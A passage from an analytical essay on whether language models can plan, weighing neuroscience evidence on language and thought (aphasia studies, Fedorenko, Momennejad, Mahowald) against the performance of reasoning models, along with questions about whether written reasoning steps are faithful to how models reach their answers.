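This is unsurprising, because reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer makes every token in a successful chain more likely, including any that contributed nothing. A model could learn to write "let me check" even if the words that follow never change its answer. Counting such phrases, or the elements in a trace, therefore doesn't show whether the model's checks affect its answers.

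Still, a model's written steps can include ones it needs to reach its answer, even if they don't give all the reasons for that answer. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a reasoning model does much worse in a long game when it loses its earlier steps. Long plans probably depend on the written steps more than multiple-choice answers do, because a model can't work out a whole long plan in the few passes before its first move.

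Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by changing those steps. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then let the model continue. The final answer often changed on some kinds of questions and hardly ever on others. The effect of a check is easier to establish in MAP, because an ordinary program passes the monitor's objection to the actor and prompts it for another move. But the monitor also writes out its reasons before its verdict, and those reasons could fail to reflect how it reached that verdict.

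## Whether brain anatomy sets limits on what a language model can do

DeepSeek trained an ordinary transformer to check its own steps and backtrack, without adding a separate module for either. In 2023, several neuroscientists had reason to doubt that this would work, based partly on language models' scores and partly on the human brain, where language and planning depend on different areas.

### Language without planning, and planning without language

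*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of language skill. Formal competence means getting the form right, for example writing "are" rather than "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". Functional competence means using language to achieve something, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. Momennejad and colleagues adopted this distinction and described their own tests as measuring functional abilities.

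Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume, as listeners tend to, that a fluent speaker can also think, because even in people the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. The language network, a group of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to sentences whether people hear, read, speak or write them. Demanding tasks such as arithmetic or tests of working memory activate the multiple demand network instead, even when the problem is given in words, as it is for a language model.

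The best evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) describe patients who have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but can still plan, do arithmetic and find their way around. Some other people with brain damage speak normally but have trouble solving problems. Brain scans of healthy people are consistent with this but are weaker evidence, because an area can be active in a task that doesn't depend on it. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes such a case.

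Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT published further evidence in July 2026. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language* reports that two patients with severe aphasia did as well as a control group at finding the hidden rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as reversing the digits. The patients explained the rules with gestures or sketches. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* reports that the researchers also scanned 29 healthy adults and found that the language network took no part in the reasoning. The multiple demand network was active when people looked for a rule but, to the researchers' surprise, not when they judged whether a conclusion followed from "if-then" statements.

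Some researchers think that language matters more than this. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with worse language also do worse on card sorting and other complex reasoning tests. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and her co-authors had gone too far in separating language from thought. But a stroke can damage neighbouring areas along with the language network, which would produce the correlation that Baldo and colleagues found. A few patients who reason well without language are enough to show that such reasoning is possible.

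### From the language network to the language model

Mahowald and colleagues argued from this evidence that predicting the next word is enough to learn formal competence but seems insufficient on its own for functional competence. They speculated that models that use language as people do would probably need separate mechanisms for the two. Engineers could build in this separation, for example by connecting a language model to a planning program, or it could emerge during training. Mahowald and colleagues said that functional competence was not out of reach for language models and granted that a system without such divisions could in theory behave the same way.

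The argument is a sound reason not to treat good prose as evidence of good planning. Using it to predict what language models can do also requires assuming that a model resembles the language network and nothing else in the brain, which is doubtful. Mahowald and colleagues point out that people put much of their reasoning and knowledge into words, so a model can learn some of it from text. The language network also works on short stretches of language. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), Fedorenko puts its limit at eight to ten words. A transformer can connect items anywhere in its context window, so it differs from the language network over the longer stretches of text that a plan would need.

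Evidence from damaged adult brains also reveals little about learning. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that even if human adults use different mechanisms for language and thought, the two need not have developed separately. A language model gets all its abilities from training, so the important question is whether one kind of training can produce both, which studies of brain-damaged patients can't answer.

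Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a separation between the two kinds of mechanism that had emerged by itself. In five models, they identified the circuit for each of ten tasks, half of them formal and half functional. A circuit is the small part of the network that is enough to perform a task when the rest is disabled. Circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with circuits for functional tasks or with one another, so there was no sign of a single language network like the brain's. However, a circuit for one formal task could perform other formal tasks better than functional ones, so the models do seem to have some division of labour.

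Neuroscientists are also still revising their account of which brain areas do what. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* describes a group of frontal areas, distinct from the multiple demand network, that respond during both deduction and the search for rules. An engineer who copied the brain's division of labour as it was understood in 2023 might have built one module for demanding reasoning, although the brain has at least two.

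### What Fedorenko has said since reasoning models appeared

Fedorenko told MIT News (*The cost of thinking*) that until recently she had expected neural networks that could reason to be "a long ways off". She changed her mind after reasoning models began to do much better at mathematics and programming.

Andrea de Varda, a researcher in Fedorenko's group, gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem and compared the time people took with the number of tokens the models generated. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both. Fedorenko called the convergence "really quite striking" because the models' developers had not aimed for it.

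*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) extended the comparison to a task in which people and models choose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and afterwards "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance, and the phone is the correct answer. After adjusting for the length of each item, the correlation between people's times and the models' token counts ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The token counts therefore accounted for between about 5% and 30% of the remaining variation in people's times.

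DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.33. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that Arthur had told to think step by step, had one of 0.20, but with 160 items the difference was too small to be reliable. Reasoning training may therefore explain little of the similarity. Arthur also warns that similar effort does not imply a similar mechanism, and cites several critics who doubt that brains and reasoning models use the same algorithms.

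Fedorenko and de Varda do not claim that the models have recreated human intelligence. De Varda suspects that the computation in a reasoning model is not linguistic, because its written steps often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. If so, language and thought could still be separate within the model, even though nobody designed it with separate parts for them. But the flawed steps are weak evidence that the computation is not linguistic, since they show only that the text is an incomplete record of it.

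In the December 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, Fedorenko compared the language network to "early LLMs", which leaves open whether later models can do more than that network does. In 2026, her colleague Hope Kean suggested only that the differences between brains and language models might offer ideas for future models.

### The missing-part argument

Momennejad bases her case for a limit on the prefrontal cortex rather than on language. In her 2024 interview with Microsoft Research, she argued that brains did not evolve "in a lump". Different parts appeared at different times, in species with different problems to solve, and damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex can impair one ability while leaving others intact. She therefore proposed identifying the basic components of intelligence and having artificial agents combine them like Lego pieces. End-to-end training instead adjusts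 a whole network at once, without assigning functions to its parts. She said the idea that one such training run could prepare a system for every new problem seemed "a little bit untenable to me, at least at this point".

She also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which she took to mean that no single machine-learning method can solve everything. The theorem concerns average performance across all possible problems, most of which have no learnable pattern. It applies to brains and collections of modules as much as to a single network, so it gives no reason to prefer modules.

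The patients are better evidence, but they show which parts of a human brain do a job, not which parts any system needs to do it. Removing the spark plugs stops a petrol car, for example, but electric cars run without any. Momennejad's remarks on evolution support this objection, because she stressed that intelligence evolved several times and that there is "not one solution to it". Fedorenko and colleagues list crows, elephants and cephalopods among the animals that solve problems impressively, and octopuses, which are cephalopods, have no prefrontal cortex.

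Later in the interview, Momennejad wondered whether developers could teach smaller language models to reason by training them on the process of reasoning as well as its results. So she was already considering training as an alternative to separate parts. DeepSeek went further in this direction with R1-Zero, which it successfully trained by rewarding only the result and its format.

### One function, many mechanisms

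Different mechanisms can perform the same function, an idea philosophers call multiple realisability. A clock can keep time with a pendulum or a quartz crystal, and knowing how one kind works is not enough to tell whether the other keeps time. Momennejad and colleagues explicitly accept this idea for cognitive abilities.

Having accepted it, they can still argue that a planner needs to represent how places are connected and keep track of its goal, but they cannot argue from the brain alone that engineers must build a separate component for each function. Premise 4 therefore needs support from facts about transformers, such as the fixed amount of computation their design allows for each token, though a chain of thought overcomes that limit.

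The brain can still be a good source of ideas, such as MAP's monitor. But the fact that the brain's arrangement works is not evidence that others would fail.

Multiple realisability also weakens arguments in favour of the models. If two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a reasoning model that takes longer on the problems that take people longer may still solve them in a very different way.

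### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Premise 3, that the failures of 2023 show a lack of ability, faces a different objection. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a person or system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence but still know the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and asks which of their odd failures reveal a deep difference from people and which are superficial.

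A defender of language models could use this distinction to excuse any failure. A reasonable test is whether the model succeeds after a change that gives it no part of the solution, such as clearer wording or more room to reason. The small model Qwen3-8B solved far more graph problems once researchers switched on its reasoning mode, so by this test its failures without that mode did not mean that the network lacked the ability.

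GPT-4 is a less clear case. The examples that helped it most contained parts of the routes it needed, and in MAP an outside program organised the steps. GPT-4 may have been unable to plan long routes on its own, but that would not show that transformers in general are unable to.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair when they judge a machine or an animal against an inflated idea of what people can do, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" and warns against in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. In Arthur's experiment, people chose the better explanation 79% of the time, but only 48% of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, slightly below chance. Few psychologists would conclude from this that people can't find explanations. The 2023 tests had no human group, so nobody can say which of GPT-4's mistakes people would also have made.

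### Three readings of the reasoning models

On one reading, reasoning models refute the 2023 argument. They are still transformers, and their developers added no counterpart of the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex. If premise 4 were right, scores should have stayed low until engineers added components for memory and control. Instead, different training enabled transformers to solve many written planning problems. GPT-4 could already write out steps and read them back, so the written steps were not a newly added memory, but the later models used them better.

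Others can argue that reasoning models have the features the neuroscientists asked for. Momennejad and colleagues wanted models that could "flexibly reflect" and plan, and reasoning models work slowly towards a goal and check their steps. Mahowald and colleagues doubted that predicting words would be enough, and developers did add a second kind of training that rewards correct answers. In 2023, a supporter of this view would have predicted that models that answer at once would still do poorly on long problems as they got larger, and that slower models that check their own work would succeed. The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues fits that prediction well.

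This second reading can easily become untestable. If any process that checks its own steps counts as a prefrontal cortex, no successful planner could be evidence against the claim that models need one. The reading makes a prediction only about models that lack such a process. Understood this way, it is compatible with the first reading, because a model can need a function without needing a separate part to perform it.

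A third reading is that the scores don't answer the question, because they do not show whether a model has a map or searches through possible routes. The model that learned Manhattan from shortest routes, for example, found excellent routes with a very poor internal map. In 2023, a supporter of this reading would have predicted that rising scores would not settle the dispute, and would have proposed changing a model's internal representation of its location to see whether its route changed to match. Researchers have done this with small models, but outsiders cannot do it with the leading reasoning models, whose weights are secret.

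This is a good reason to be cautious about maps inside the network, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models plan. Momennejad and colleagues define an ability by what a system does, and by that definition long, valid plans for new problems are strong evidence of planning. The models also write some of their maps down, as GPT-6 Astra did in its notes, so people can inspect them.

### Which claim, and about which system

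Some of the disagreement disappears once we account for when each claim was made. Momennejad and colleagues write in their discussion that the "current generation" of models has limited or no cognitive maps, and Momennejad added "at least at this point" to her doubts about end-to-end training. No later model can refute a statement about GPT-4, but later transformers are relevant evidence for claims about the design. Easterbrook and Momennejad make such a claim when they call for architectures "beyond transformers", as do Patel, Wang and Fan when they describe transformer attention as "fundamentally limited".

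Momennejad and colleagues also made the more modest suggestion that smaller models with a well-designed, brain-inspired structure might reach the same skills with less energy. The success of reasoning models does not disprove this, because they gained much of their ability by doing more computation for each answer. It is therefore not evidence that the transformer is efficient at planning.

The 2023 conclusion that language models cannot plan holds up best for models that answer at once, which are the closest to the brain's language network, though even they can join two stated relations. For models that reason first, the conclusion is wrong on many written problems. The phrase "out-of-the-box" now includes this kind of reasoning, because developers supply models that reason without being asked.

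It is harder to judge whether a language model can plan when it uses tools. If the model passes a problem to a planning program, the whole system plans, but the model may only have translated the problem. Mahowald and colleagues excluded such cases by limiting their criticism to "non-augmented" models. The distinction is less clear when the model writes the program itself, as GPT-6 Astra did for a maze whose rules it had just discovered. Momennejad and colleagues preferred to see language models as machines programmed in ordinary English, so a person who writes a detailed prompt supplies part of the plan. In the maze game, no one had written a route or search procedure into the prompt.
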